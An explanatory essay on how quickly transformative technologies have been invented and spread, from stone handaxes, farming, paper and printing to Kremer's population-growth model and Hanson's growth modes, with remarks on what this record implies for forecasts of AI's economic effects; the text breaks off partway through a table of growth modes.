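# How fast transformative technologies arrive and spread, and what the record implies for forecasts of AI-driven change

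## What it means for a technology to arrive

Technological change is the process by which people invent new tools and methods, put them to use, and come to live and work differently as a result. It was very slow for nearly all of human history. *Technology over the long run* (Roser, 2023) dates the first stone tools to 3.4 million years ago and the control of fire to about 1 million years ago. Anatomically modern humans have existed for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time people could expect to use much the same tools as their great-grandparents. Farming, writing and the wheel all appeared within the last 12,000 years, and major inventions have followed one another quickly since about 1800. Radio, television, the internet, smartphones and artificial intelligence (AI) all date from the last 130 years or so.

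The five names above do not mark the same kind of event, so the list does not establish that everything about technology has sped up, or that AI will change society faster than anything before it. Researchers gave AI its name in 1956, thirteen years before the first message crossed ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. AI comes last on the list only if one counts from when the public began to use it, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Dating radio from Guglielmo Marconi's experiments in the 1890s and AI from ChatGPT compares an invention with widespread use.

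### Four intervals

"Speed" can refer to at least four different delays:

1. The time between one major invention and the next.
2. The time from an invention to its first practical use. Economists who measure this country by country call it the adoption lag: the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country.
3. The time from first use to wide use. This is the main part of diffusion, the spread of a technology among people, firms or countries.
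4. The time from wide use to social or economic change. If the change in question is a measurable rise in output per hour worked, economists speak of a productivity lag.

Any of these can shrink while another stays the same. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) follows 31 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries and estimates that adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Part of that fall may not be real, since nobody can yet observe a 50-year delay for something invented in 2000. Intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses a technology once it has it, has not changed as sharply. Developing economies still average 53% of the level in advanced ones. So new technologies reach poorer countries sooner than they used to, but those countries don't necessarily make full use of them.

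Computing is another mixed case. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares the spread of electricity and information technology in the United States. The price of computing fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity, yet American industry adopted computers more slowly than electric motors. The comparison is rough, because the paper measures electricity by its share of factory horsepower and computing by its share of the capital stock, and its data stop in 2003. Still, it suggests that a technology that improves faster does not necessarily spread faster. Wide economic gains were also slow to follow in both cases. The paper dates the arrival of electricity to 1894, but growth in output per hour began to rise only after 1915.

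### General-purpose technologies

Some inventions matter mainly because they make other inventions possible. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. The standard definition, from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992; journal version 1995), has three parts. The technology is pervasive, meaning many industries use it as an input. It keeps improving. It also has "innovational complementarities", which means that improvements in the core technology raise the return on research in the industries that use it, and advances in those industries raise the return on improving the core technology.

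Electric motors show how the last property works. A steam-powered factory carried power to its machines through shafts and belts, so managers had to place the machines that used the most power near the engine. Small electric motors let them put each machine where the flow of work required it. Cheaper power accounted for part of the gain, but much of it came from redesigning the factory. Similarly, electronic chips took over the mixing of fuel and air in car engines once they were cheap enough, though Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that few people would once have thought of that job as a kind of computing.

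The same property helps explain why large effects can be slow to appear. A chip maker captures only some of the value that its customers create with better chips, so it invests less than would be best for everyone. The customers cannot be sure what next year's chips will do, so they underinvest too. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg show in a formal model that ordinary market dealings between the two sides produce too little innovation and delay it too long.

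Of the five technologies in the opening puzzle, the internet has the clearest claim to being a general-purpose technology. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, say that both computers and the internet grew into general-purpose technologies, to the surprise of many. They mention radios and television sets only as things that electricity powers. A smartphone is a pocket computer with a wireless link to the internet, so it is best seen as an application of computing, though plenty of firms build on it. Radio is harder to classify. The household receiver is an appliance, but radio transmission has a stronger claim to being general-purpose because it also underlies radar, mobile phones and Wi-Fi.

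AI can count as a general-purpose technology even though it depends on computers and electricity, as the internet does. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI entered this category fairly recently. Older systems learned one task each, such as predicting pneumonia from one hospital's records, whereas models trained in advance on huge bodies of text can do many. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states without qualification that AI meets all three conditions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, assessed generative AI against each condition and found "suggestive evidence". The more cautious verdict seems right. Rapid improvement is easy to document, and so are knock-on inventions such as agents that write and test software. Pervasiveness is less settled, because in the surveys Baily, Byrne and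 colleagues cite, which run to early 2026, many workers had tried AI but relatively few used it often.

The boundary between general-purpose technologies and other technologies is not sharp. The economic historian Alexander Field has objected that a felt-tipped pen is general in purpose but trivial in effect, while the cotton gin had one purpose and enormous effects. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has close substitutes, which a true general-purpose technology lacks, and that a single-purpose machine can still be important under their theory. Mokyr (2006), reviewing *Economic Transformations*, an earlier book by the same three economists, wondered why their list included ships and the printing press but not the screw. The three economists accept that the difference between general-purpose and other technologies is one of degree. On their account, the electronic computer was clearly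 not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious moment of change in between. Any count of how many such technologies appear per century therefore depends a good deal on the counter's judgment about which ones qualify.

Belonging to the category does not guarantee upheaval either. Bekar and colleagues include lasers, which hospitals, shops and astronomers all use, but which fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. They keep economic effects out of the definition because, if it admitted only technologies that transformed the economy, we could no longer ask how often technologies in the category do so.

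The quick spread of an appliance is poor evidence of how quickly the system it depends on can spread. A family that bought a television in the 1950s plugged it into a socket that was already there, but electricity could reach homes only after power stations, cables and house wiring were built.

### The S-curve and hybrid corn

When researchers plot the share of people or firms using a new technology against time, they usually get an S-curve: slow growth at first, then fast growth, then slow growth again near a ceiling. The most common formula for it is the logistic:

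share = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling (the share that will eventually adopt), b sets the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. exp means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The share grows at a rate of b × share × (1 − share/K). Growth is slow when few people have the technology or few are left to adopt it, and fastest when the share is half of K.

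Suppose the ceiling, K, is 100%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(share/(K − share)) = a + bt, where ln is the natural logarithm. The left side rises by about 4.4 as the share grows from 10% to 90%, from about −2.2 to about +2.2. The right side rises by b each year, so this growth takes about 4.4/b years, which is about 11 years when b = 0.4 and about 44 when b = 0.1. At a 50% share, the faster technology gains 10 percentage points a year and the slower one gains 2.5.

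The economic study of these curves began with seed corn. Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, and it yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the ordinary varieties American farmers had been planting. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Each curve summarized the data for one place in three numbers: a ceiling (K), a slope (b) and an origin (the date when planting reached 10% of the ceiling).

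Hybrid corn took longer to become a usable product than to spread through Iowa. The geneticist G. H. Shull proposed the basic method in 1908, but the seed was too expensive to sell. Donald Jones found a practical way to produce it in 1918. Farmers could not buy good hybrids in commercial quantities until the early 1930s, more than a decade after Jones's breakthrough. Hybrids then went from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940.

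Alabama's origin was around 1948, compared with 1936 for Iowa. Its slope was 0.51, compared with Iowa's 1.02, and its ceiling was 80%, compared with 100%. By the formula, Alabama needed nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, while Iowa needed a little over four.

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against being too quick to blame conservative farmers for the South's slow adoption of hybrid corn. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region's climate and pests, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to places with dense corn acreage, where they expected the most profit. How quickly use spread once hybrids were available depended more on what farmers stood to gain, since the same percentage improvement means more extra bushels on good land than on poor land. In the dry western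 parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids were often unprofitable, and use levelled off at around 30 to 60%.

Sociologists had explained adoption by education, personality and social standing. Griliches tried a measure of living standards and found that it did not account for the differences between states, though he allowed that social factors might decide which individual farmers adopted first. He also admitted that poor corn land and poor farmers tend to occur together, so although his case for profit is strong, his data could not fully rule out the social explanation.

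An S-shaped adoption curve is limited evidence of why a technology spread, because at least two kinds of model can produce one. In "epidemic" models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so each new user helps it spread until few non-users remain. In "rank" models, potential adopters differ in size, skills or needs, and more of them find the technology worth having as it improves or gets cheaper. Griliches treated the curve as a summary of the data and declined to argue that the logistic was better than other S-shaped formulas.

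The logistic curve has other limits as a forecasting tool. It never reaches zero, so researchers must choose a start date, and that choice can reverse a comparison between two technologies. The ceiling is also very hard to estimate early on. While adoption is still at a percent or two, a technology heading for 20% of households and one heading for 80% can follow almost the same path. Griliches estimated his ceilings by eye, from data that covered most of the transition in many states. The curve also describes only how many people have adopted a technology. Fink and colleagues cite earlier cross-country work in which the logistic typically stopped fitting the data once researchers also counted how much each adopter used the technology.

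### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An S-curve suits a single technology with a limited number of possible users. World population, economic output and the total stock of inventions have no obvious ceiling, and researchers usually ask whether they grow exponentially or hyperbolically.

In exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling is quicker than the last. Michael Kremer's model of population, in which more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people, leads to hyperbolic growth. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, both kinds of growth start with a doubling time of 100 years.

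| Size of the quantity | Exponential: years to double | Hyperbolic: years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 to 8 | 100 | 25 |
| 8 to 16 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 100 | 6.25 |
| Total time from 1 to 32 | 500 | about 194 |

The hyperbolic total never passes 200 years, no matter how many rows are added. The formula reaches infinity on a definite date, which no real quantity can do, so hyperbolic growth has to break down at some point. A hyperbolic curve that fits the past well may therefore be a bad guide to the future.

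The distinction also changes what we can conclude from the opening puzzle. If the stock of inventions doubled every century, half of all inventions ever made would date from the latest century, whichever century one lived in. Steady exponential growth would therefore also produce a crowd of recent inventions. But the growth rate must have been far lower for most of the past 300,000 years, because doubling every century would have meant 3,000 doublings, which is absurd. It remains unclear whether the rate rose smoothly, as in the hyperbolic case, or in a few jumps.

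### What different records can measure

Archaeologists can only roughly estimate the time between early inventions, because the oldest surviving example of a tool may be much younger than the first one made. Lists of inventions and patent records cover the same interval for recent centuries. Cross-country data show how long after its invention a technology reached each country and how intensively it was used there afterward, and household surveys track its spread from first use to wide use. Histories of productivity provide evidence on the delay between wide use and economic change. Long series of population and output reflect the combined result of all four intervals without separating them, but they begin thousands of years before anyone collected adoption data. Surveys of generative AI use mostly begin after 2022, so they have so far recorded little beyond the early part of its spread.

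## Archaeological and historical records of technology before 1800

The best-known case of slow technological change is the Acheulean handaxe, a stone flaked on both faces to leave a long cutting edge. Its makers used it mostly to butcher animals. The oldest known examples are about 1.76 million years old, and the youngest are between 200,000 and 300,000 years old. *The acheulean handaxe* (Corbey, Jagich and colleagues, 2016) puts this span at roughly a hundred thousand generations. Later handaxes tend to be smaller, thinner and more finely made, but the basic design is recognizable from South Africa to England.

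Tools changed much faster afterward. By about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in Africa were preparing blocks of stone so they could strike off flakes of a planned shape, and styles came to differ more between regions. One southern African style, the Still Bay point, lasted only from about 77,000 to 70,000 years ago (Key 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*).

### Why the pace rose

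Corbey and colleagues dispute the common explanation that modern behavior arose because brains improved, giving people better working memory or reasoning. They argue that no date for the improvement fits the evidence. An improvement about 100,000 years ago would explain why signs of modern behavior appear at African sites by 70,000 to 90,000 years ago, but not why they disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and returned later, at different times in different places. If the improvement happened about 45,000 years ago in Europe, people in Southeast Asia and Australia must have developed the same abilities separately or received them from Europe, and neither seems likely.

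Another explanation is population growth, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who can match the best toolmaker of the previous generation. But several studies of recorded hunter-gatherer societies found no tendency for larger populations to have more complex tools.

Corbey and colleagues prefer to think that people came to rely more on learning from one another. Modern hunter-gatherers often live in camps with many unrelated people, which gives them more chances to see an unfamiliar technique. If groups became more open, new methods would have spread more easily without any change in the brain. This is plausible, but there is very little direct evidence of how people grouped themselves 300,000 years ago.

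Technology may also have changed without anything else having to change first. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, simulated a population whose members occasionally make a "lucky leap", an invention that makes a set of related tools possible. The simulated people also forget tools, and when they forget a leap they lose the tools that depended on it. Gains and losses eventually balance, and in one run with 20 people the number of tools levelled off at around 480.

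Very rarely, a leap increases the food supply, and so the population, or makes knowledge harder to lose, as writing did. The stock of tools then grows quickly to a new plateau. In the simplest version, the plateau rises with the square of the population, because more people invent more and forget less. The simulation therefore produces long quiet periods and sudden bursts without any change in brains or climate. This weakens the inference that a long stable period means a long wait before the next burst, though it doesn't establish that prehistory worked this way.

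### Whether the handaxe is a fair baseline

Most archaeologists assume that people learned to make handaxes by watching others, but Corbey and colleagues suggest that the behavior was at least partly genetic. In experiments, people who copy an object typically get its dimensions wrong by 3 to 5%, and the errors compound as each copy becomes the next person's model. Over a million years, shapes and sizes should have changed a great deal, yet one study of a large sample of handaxes found less variation in size than copying errors alone should have produced. Handaxes also changed little as their makers moved into new climates. Making them took skill, but that doesn't rule out a genetic basis, because long-tailed tits build intricate nests from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spiderweb with little or no social learning.

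Hosfield, Cole and McNabb reply in *Less of a Bird's Song than a Hard Rock Ensemble* that handaxes vary more than this account allows. At Swanscombe, on the Thames, small pointed handaxes dominate the lower layers and oval ones the upper. At Boxgrove, in southern England, toolmakers finished handaxes with a sharpening blow across the tip unusually often. It is hard to see why a gene for that blow would have been so local. Hosfield and colleagues also ask why a butchery knife should change with the climate, since carcasses need cutting up everywhere.

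In *Further Thoughts on Genetic Arguments for Handaxes*, McNabb concedes that nobody had independently tested the cultural explanation, though he still thinks it is right. He also describes an alternative from Thomas Wynn and John Gowlett, who argue that function largely determines the form of a large hand-held cutting tool, because it must have a rounded butt to grip, enough width to support an edge, and its weight in the right place.

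Social learning better explains local habits like the one at Boxgrove, but it does not rule out a genetic contribution to the general design, which is all that Corbey and colleagues propose. Either way, the handaxe is a poor baseline for human inventiveness. If its design was partly genetic, its long life reflects the pace of biological evolution, and if practical needs fixed the design, there may have been little to improve. Its makers were also mostly *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, and it was disappearing by the time our own species was becoming established, so comparing handaxes with smartphones is partly a comparison between species.

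### Measuring complexity

A more systematic approach is to count the steps needed to make each tool. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) does this for the whole stone-tool record. Its baseline for how complex a tool could get if nobody built on earlier generations' knowledge comes from the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, and from experiments in which beginners flaked stone or researchers struck it at random.

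*ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports that toolmaking from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago stayed within the baseline range of one to six steps. From then until about 600,000 years ago it took four to seven steps, barely above the baseline. After that it took five to 18. The rise in complexity therefore began well before the handaxe disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with any account that puts the whole change at 300,000 to 200,000 years ago.

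Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, had already questioned whether data of this kind can establish a general trend. An earlier count by Perreault and others had used the tools that archaeologists treat as typical of each period, which leaves out the simple tools people kept making. For example, the only step in producing some grinding stones from early farming societies was finding a suitable rock. Vaesen and Houkes also cite a study of 11,667 stone artifacts from a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, which found that the median number of blows needed to make one did not change over about 95,000 years.

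The 2024 study is broader and has a proper baseline, but it only partly answers this objection. Paige and Perreault worked from published descriptions of technologies, which are not a random sample of everything people made. The lower end of their range also rose only from four steps to five, while the upper end rose from seven to 18. The study is therefore good evidence that the most complex stone tools became more complex, but much weaker evidence that tools in general did.

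Stone tools are only part of the archaeological record. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) lists 103 innovations, including glues, burials, pigments and fishing methods, with the date when each became established. Eighteen date from before 600,000 years ago, 33 from between then and 100,000 years ago, and 52 from the last 100,000 years. The average rate rose from about one new entry per 150,000 years to one per 15,000, and then to one per 2,000. These rates depend on what the list includes and how it separates entries. Fifteen of the latest 52 are kinds of ornament or art, and painting in one color and painting in several colors count as separate entries.

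### Lost tools and uncertain dates

Wood, hide and plant fiber usually rot, so early technology may look simpler than it was. Colagè and d'Errico tested for this by scoring each innovation on their list on how well it survives and how easily archaeologists can recognize it. The scores explained only about 3% of the variation in dates, which suggests that these biases don't greatly distort the dates of the listed innovations, but the test can't cover tools that left no trace. The oldest wooden spears Key mentions date from around 400,000 years ago, but he suspects from the shoulder anatomy of *Homo erectus* that people were throwing wooden weapons long before that.

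Even durable tools have uncertain start dates. The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old, but Key estimates statistically, from the spacing of the known sites, that human ancestors began making them about 3.9 million years ago. Dates also depend on what counts as a first appearance. Key dates barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago, while Colagè and d'Errico, who date a tool from when it appears consistently, put them at 95,000 years ago. The choice of definition alone could therefore move barbed bone points by about 700,000 years on a chart of inventions.

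Lists of first appearances also don't show when skills were later lost. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in time between early African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the basic knowledge of how to flake stone. The disappearance of modern-looking behavior after 75,000 years ago suggests that more elaborate skills were easier to lose.

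### The spread of farming

Archaeologists can measure the spread of farming as well as its invention. They use radiocarbon to date the earliest farming sites in each area, then plot the dates against distance from a possible starting point. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, did this with 735 sites and 35 possible starting points. With the best starting points, the dates closely fit a steady speed of 0.6 to 1.3 kilometers a year. Farming reached Greece before 6500 BC and Britain around 4000 BC.

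The standard model of this process is the "wave of advance", which Albert Ammerman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza proposed in 1971 using dates from 53 sites, as *Go West, Early Man* (2005) describes. Farmers multiply at the edge of the settled area, and some of their children move a short way into new land. In the basic version, the speed of the front is:

speed = 2 × √(a × D)

Here a is the population growth rate where land is plentiful, and D measures how widely people scatter when they move. With growth of 3.2% a year and a D of 15.4 square kilometers a year, the front moves 1.4 kilometers a year. Joaquim Fort and Vicenç Méndez pointed out in 1999 that children have to grow up before they move away. With a generation of 25 years, their correction divides the speed by 1.4, to almost exactly one kilometer a year.

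The agreement is impressive, but it is for an average speed. *Space Competition and Time Delays in Human Range Expansions* maps 902 dates and finds that the farming front slowed toward the Atlantic coast. The model also mainly describes the movement of people. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki, 2020) notes that ancient DNA shows farming crossed most of Europe because farmers of Anatolian origin moved in, while local hunter-gatherers continued to live alongside them and mostly did not take up farming. One kilometer a year is therefore closer to the speed at which farming families multiplied and moved than to the speed at which people can learn a useful technique from their neighbors.

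### From China to Europe

Written records let us follow later inventions more closely. Chinese tradition credits paper to Cai Lun, a court official, in AD 105, though archaeologists have found pieces more than two centuries older. Papermakers were working in Samarkand and Baghdad in the eighth century, in Egypt by the tenth, in Spain by the twelfth and in Italy by the thirteenth. Germany had its first paper mill in 1390 and England in the 1490s. Paper spread unevenly. After Cai Lun, it took more than six centuries to reach Samarkand, then reached Baghdad within a few decades, so the average speed from Cai Lun to Spain, about nine kilometers a year, is misleading.

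It was not unusual for a technique to appear in Europe a thousand years after it appeared in China. The historian of science Joseph Needham compared the first evidence from each and put the lag at ten to twelve centuries for cast iron, nine or ten for the wheelbarrow, six for block printing, five or six for gunpowder, four for the sternpost rudder and two for the use of the compass at sea.

Later Chinese inventions seem to have reached Europe faster, but this is partly because they had less time to show a long lag. Portuguese ships reached China in the 1510s, and a lag was unlikely to last much longer once there was direct contact. A technique developed in China around 1100 was therefore unlikely to show a lag of ten centuries, while one from 200 BC had ample time to do so. Right-censoring causes a similar problem in modern adoption data.

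Europeans may also have invented some techniques independently, in which case Needham's lags between the Chinese and European dates do not measure diffusion. Greek soldiers had a kind of crossbow by about 400 BC, and Greek building accounts from around the same time may refer to a wheelbarrow. Printers in China were using movable type in the 1040s, four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but nobody has found a document connecting his work to theirs.

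Marshall Hodgson, a historian of the Islamic world, judged that the agrarian civilizations of Europe, Asia and North Africa adopted one another's basic advances within four or five centuries, and gunpowder weapons sooner. This is shorter than many of Needham's figures. Hodgson was referring to advances important enough to change the balance between societies, which rulers had strong reasons to copy. He based his estimate on overall judgment rather than a dataset. Four or five centuries is a reasonable figure for important techniques in the later Middle Ages, but too short for paper or cast iron.

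### The printing press

Printing spread much faster in fifteenth-century Europe. Gutenberg had a working press in Mainz by about 1450. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in *The Coming of the Book*, count about 110 European towns with presses by 1480 and 236 by 1500.

When the printing press appeared, several things that other inventions had to wait for were already in place. Paper mills were operating in several countries, wine and cloth makers used screw presses, and universities, churches and merchants wanted books. A printer could also take the necessary skill to another town and set up shop without waiting for anyone to build roads or mines.

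Even so, the printing press spread unevenly. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, but the first press there to print Turkish in Arabic script opened only in the 1720s. Distance cannot explain a gap of more than two centuries within one city. Historians disagree about how much official restrictions, opposition from scribes, and weak demand for printed books contributed to the delay.

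The European figures also measure only how soon a town got its first press. Most Europeans in 1500 could not read, so wide use took much longer. The economic effects were gradual. Jeremiah Dittmar found in 2011 that cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities.

### The speed of news

Slow communication seems an obvious reason for the long delays before 1800. Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) gives figures on how long news of major events took to reach London.

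| Event | Days to reach London | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Nile, 1798 | 62 | 1.4 |
| Battle of Trafalgar, 1805 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Earthquake in Kutch, India, 1819 | 153 | 1.1 |
| Delhi massacre, 1857 | 46 | 3.8 |
| Assassination of Abraham Lincoln, 1865 | 13 | 12 |
| Earthquake in Nobi, Japan, 1891 | 1 | 246 |

Steamships and railways account for some of the increase in the speed of news before 1865, but long-distance telegraph cables brought the largest gain. News of Lincoln's death in 1865 still crossed the Atlantic by ship, because the first lasting cable did not open until 1866. News from Asia traveled about 65 times faster in 1891 than in 1857.

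Yet technology spread far more slowly than even one mile an hour. At that speed, a message could travel the roughly 5,000 miles from China to Europe in about seven months, while papermaking took a thousand years. Few travelers made the whole journey, and fewer still were papermakers. A merchant could report that paper existed without knowing how to beat the fiber or form the sheet, and a region with few readers had little reason to learn. The telegraph removed the delay in hearing about an invention, but that had always been a small part of the time it took to spread.

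## Population and output over thousands of years

Dates for paper and printing show how fast particular techniques spread, but not whether technology as a whole was speeding up. Economists have tried to measure that indirectly, using population growth as a rough measure of technological progress. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so better tools and crops mainly increased the population rather than income per person.

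### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into a short mathematical model. It starts from the fact that people can share an idea without using it up. Only one farmer at a time can use a particular plow, but any number can copy its design, and inventing it costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas:

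growth rate of technology = g × P

Here P is population and g is research productivity per person.

Technology in turn limits population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before:

income per person = A / P^(1 − a)

A is the level of technology and 1 − a is land's share of output. When technology improves, income rises above subsistence and population grows until income falls back. If income always returns to the same level, P^(1 − a) must grow in step with A, which gives:

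growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1 − a)

Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate of land's share. At that figure, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

Putting the two relationships together gives:

growth rate of population = b × P, where b = g / (1 − a)

The growth rate is proportional to population itself, which is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth. To see where it leads, write it as dP/dt = bP² and divide both sides by P². The result is that 1/P falls by the same amount, b, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date T:

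1/P = b(T − t), so P = 1 / (b(T − t))

Population goes to infinity as t approaches T. The growth rate at any moment is 1/(T − t), so the time left until T is one divided by the growth rate, which is 100 years at 1% a year and 50 years at 2%.

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve to population data in 1960. They announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, von Foerster's birthday. World population in 2023 was only about 8 billion.

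The model describes the whole world rather than single countries because countries can use one another's inventions. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich even though it didn't invent much of the technology it uses.

It also assumes that a new idea improves technology by a fixed percentage, however advanced technology already is. The economist Charles Jones called this arbitrary. If each idea instead adds a fixed amount, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(2/3) rather than to P. Growth still accelerates, and the formula still gives an infinite population on a definite date, as it does for any power of P above zero.

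### The model against its own data

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. He regressed the population growth rate in each period on population at the start of that period. Growth was 0.524 percentage points a year higher for every extra billion people, with an intercept close to zero, and starting population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The slope would have been zero if technology had improved at a steady rate regardless of population. Three other population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

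Kremer's line fits the data much less closely before 1750. The table compares average growth rates calculated from his main series with the rates the line implies for the population at the start of each period.

| Period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth implied by Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 0.003% |
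| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.14% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.54% | 0.38% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.03% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.90% | 1.58% |

Growth fell by almost two-thirds in the first millennium AD, even though there were over three times as many potential inventors in AD 1 as in 1000 BC. It did not regain its earlier pace until after 1500. Growth never slows on a smooth hyperbolic curve, so this 1,500-year slowdown does not fit one.

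The line explains 92% of the variation despite fitting the early growth rates so badly, because those rates are all tiny. An error of 0.09 percentage points equals most of the growth rate in the last millennium BC, but it barely affects the fit of a regression that includes growth of 2% a year. The 92% therefore mainly reflects the fit over the last 250 years.

Kremer argues that population growth was already speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. He compares average growth of 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 with 0.073% between AD 1 and 1600. But the earlier average includes 5,000 years in which population barely grew. If the comparison begins in 1000 BC instead, growth is lower in the second period. He attributes the weak periods to disasters such as the decline of the Roman Empire, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. This is reasonable, since the Mongol conquests alone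 cut China's population from 115 million to 86 million. However, the theory is hard to test on a record of only ten or twelve thousand years if a thousand years of slow growth can be put down to disasters.

The slowdown may not be real either. In the series that Kremer reprints, estimates of world population in AD 1 range from 133 million to 300 million. If the true figure was about 113 million, population grew at the same rate before and after AD 1. If it was 300 million, population barely grew for the next thousand years.

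### Regions cut off from one another

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions rather than growth rates. When the last Ice Age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. People in these regions then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have advanced furthest.

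| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. Kremer ranks the Americas behind the Old World, though they had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. Tasmanians had once made bone tools but lost the skill, much as small populations do in the simulation by Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman. On Flinders Island, with about 680 square kilometers of land, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

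Kremer calculates that four regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included. Those odds overstate the case, because large regions had other advantages. Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and an east–west shape that helped crops spread. And the studies of recorded hunter-gatherers described in the previous section found no tendency for larger groups to have more complex tools.

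Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, he had to make b more than six times as large as in his regression. Even then, the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate of the actual density. He shows that a higher starting population, with sub-Saharan Africa treated as a separate region, would close much of the gap. The comparison supports the idea that isolation and small populations slow technological progress, but it can't establish that progress is proportional to population.

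### Why the pattern broke around 1960

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half, whereas Kremer's line implies growth of about 4.2% a year for a population of 8 billion. Korotayev also finds, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, that population followed a hyperbolic curve only up to the 1970s.

The simple model fails here because it assumes that population responds instantly to any rise in income, but people can only have children so fast. Once technology improves faster than population can keep up, income per person starts to rise and keeps rising. At low incomes this speeds up population growth, largely because fewer people die young. At higher incomes parents tend to have fewer children because their time is worth more, women can earn more in paid work, and families spend more on educating each child. Worldwide,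 births per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s.

In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth eventually falls because people become rich, not because they run out of food. This accounts for the direction of the change, but Kremer took the link between high incomes and small families from existing evidence, and the model does not predict when growth will start to fall.

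A report by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy places the decisive break earlier, in the late nineteenth century. By then birth rates were falling in the richest countries, where most research took place, although falling death rates kept world population growth rising for several more decades. Davidson argues that economic growth used to accelerate because extra output supported more people, as well as more machines and better technology. Once extra output no longer led to more people, the remaining feedback was too weak to keep growth accelerating, though AI might restore the acceleration by doing the work of additional people. This would explain why income per person in the United States has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, even though economic growth had accelerated over the previous ten thousand years.

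### Hanson's growth modes

Since population no longer tracks technology well, later researchers have mostly studied the total output of the world economy. For early periods the switch makes little difference, because they estimate output by multiplying population by an income per person near subsistence.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that output grew in a series of distinct modes, each with its own constant doubling time. In a paper first written in 1998 and revised in 2000, Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC. His preferred version has three modes:

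| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
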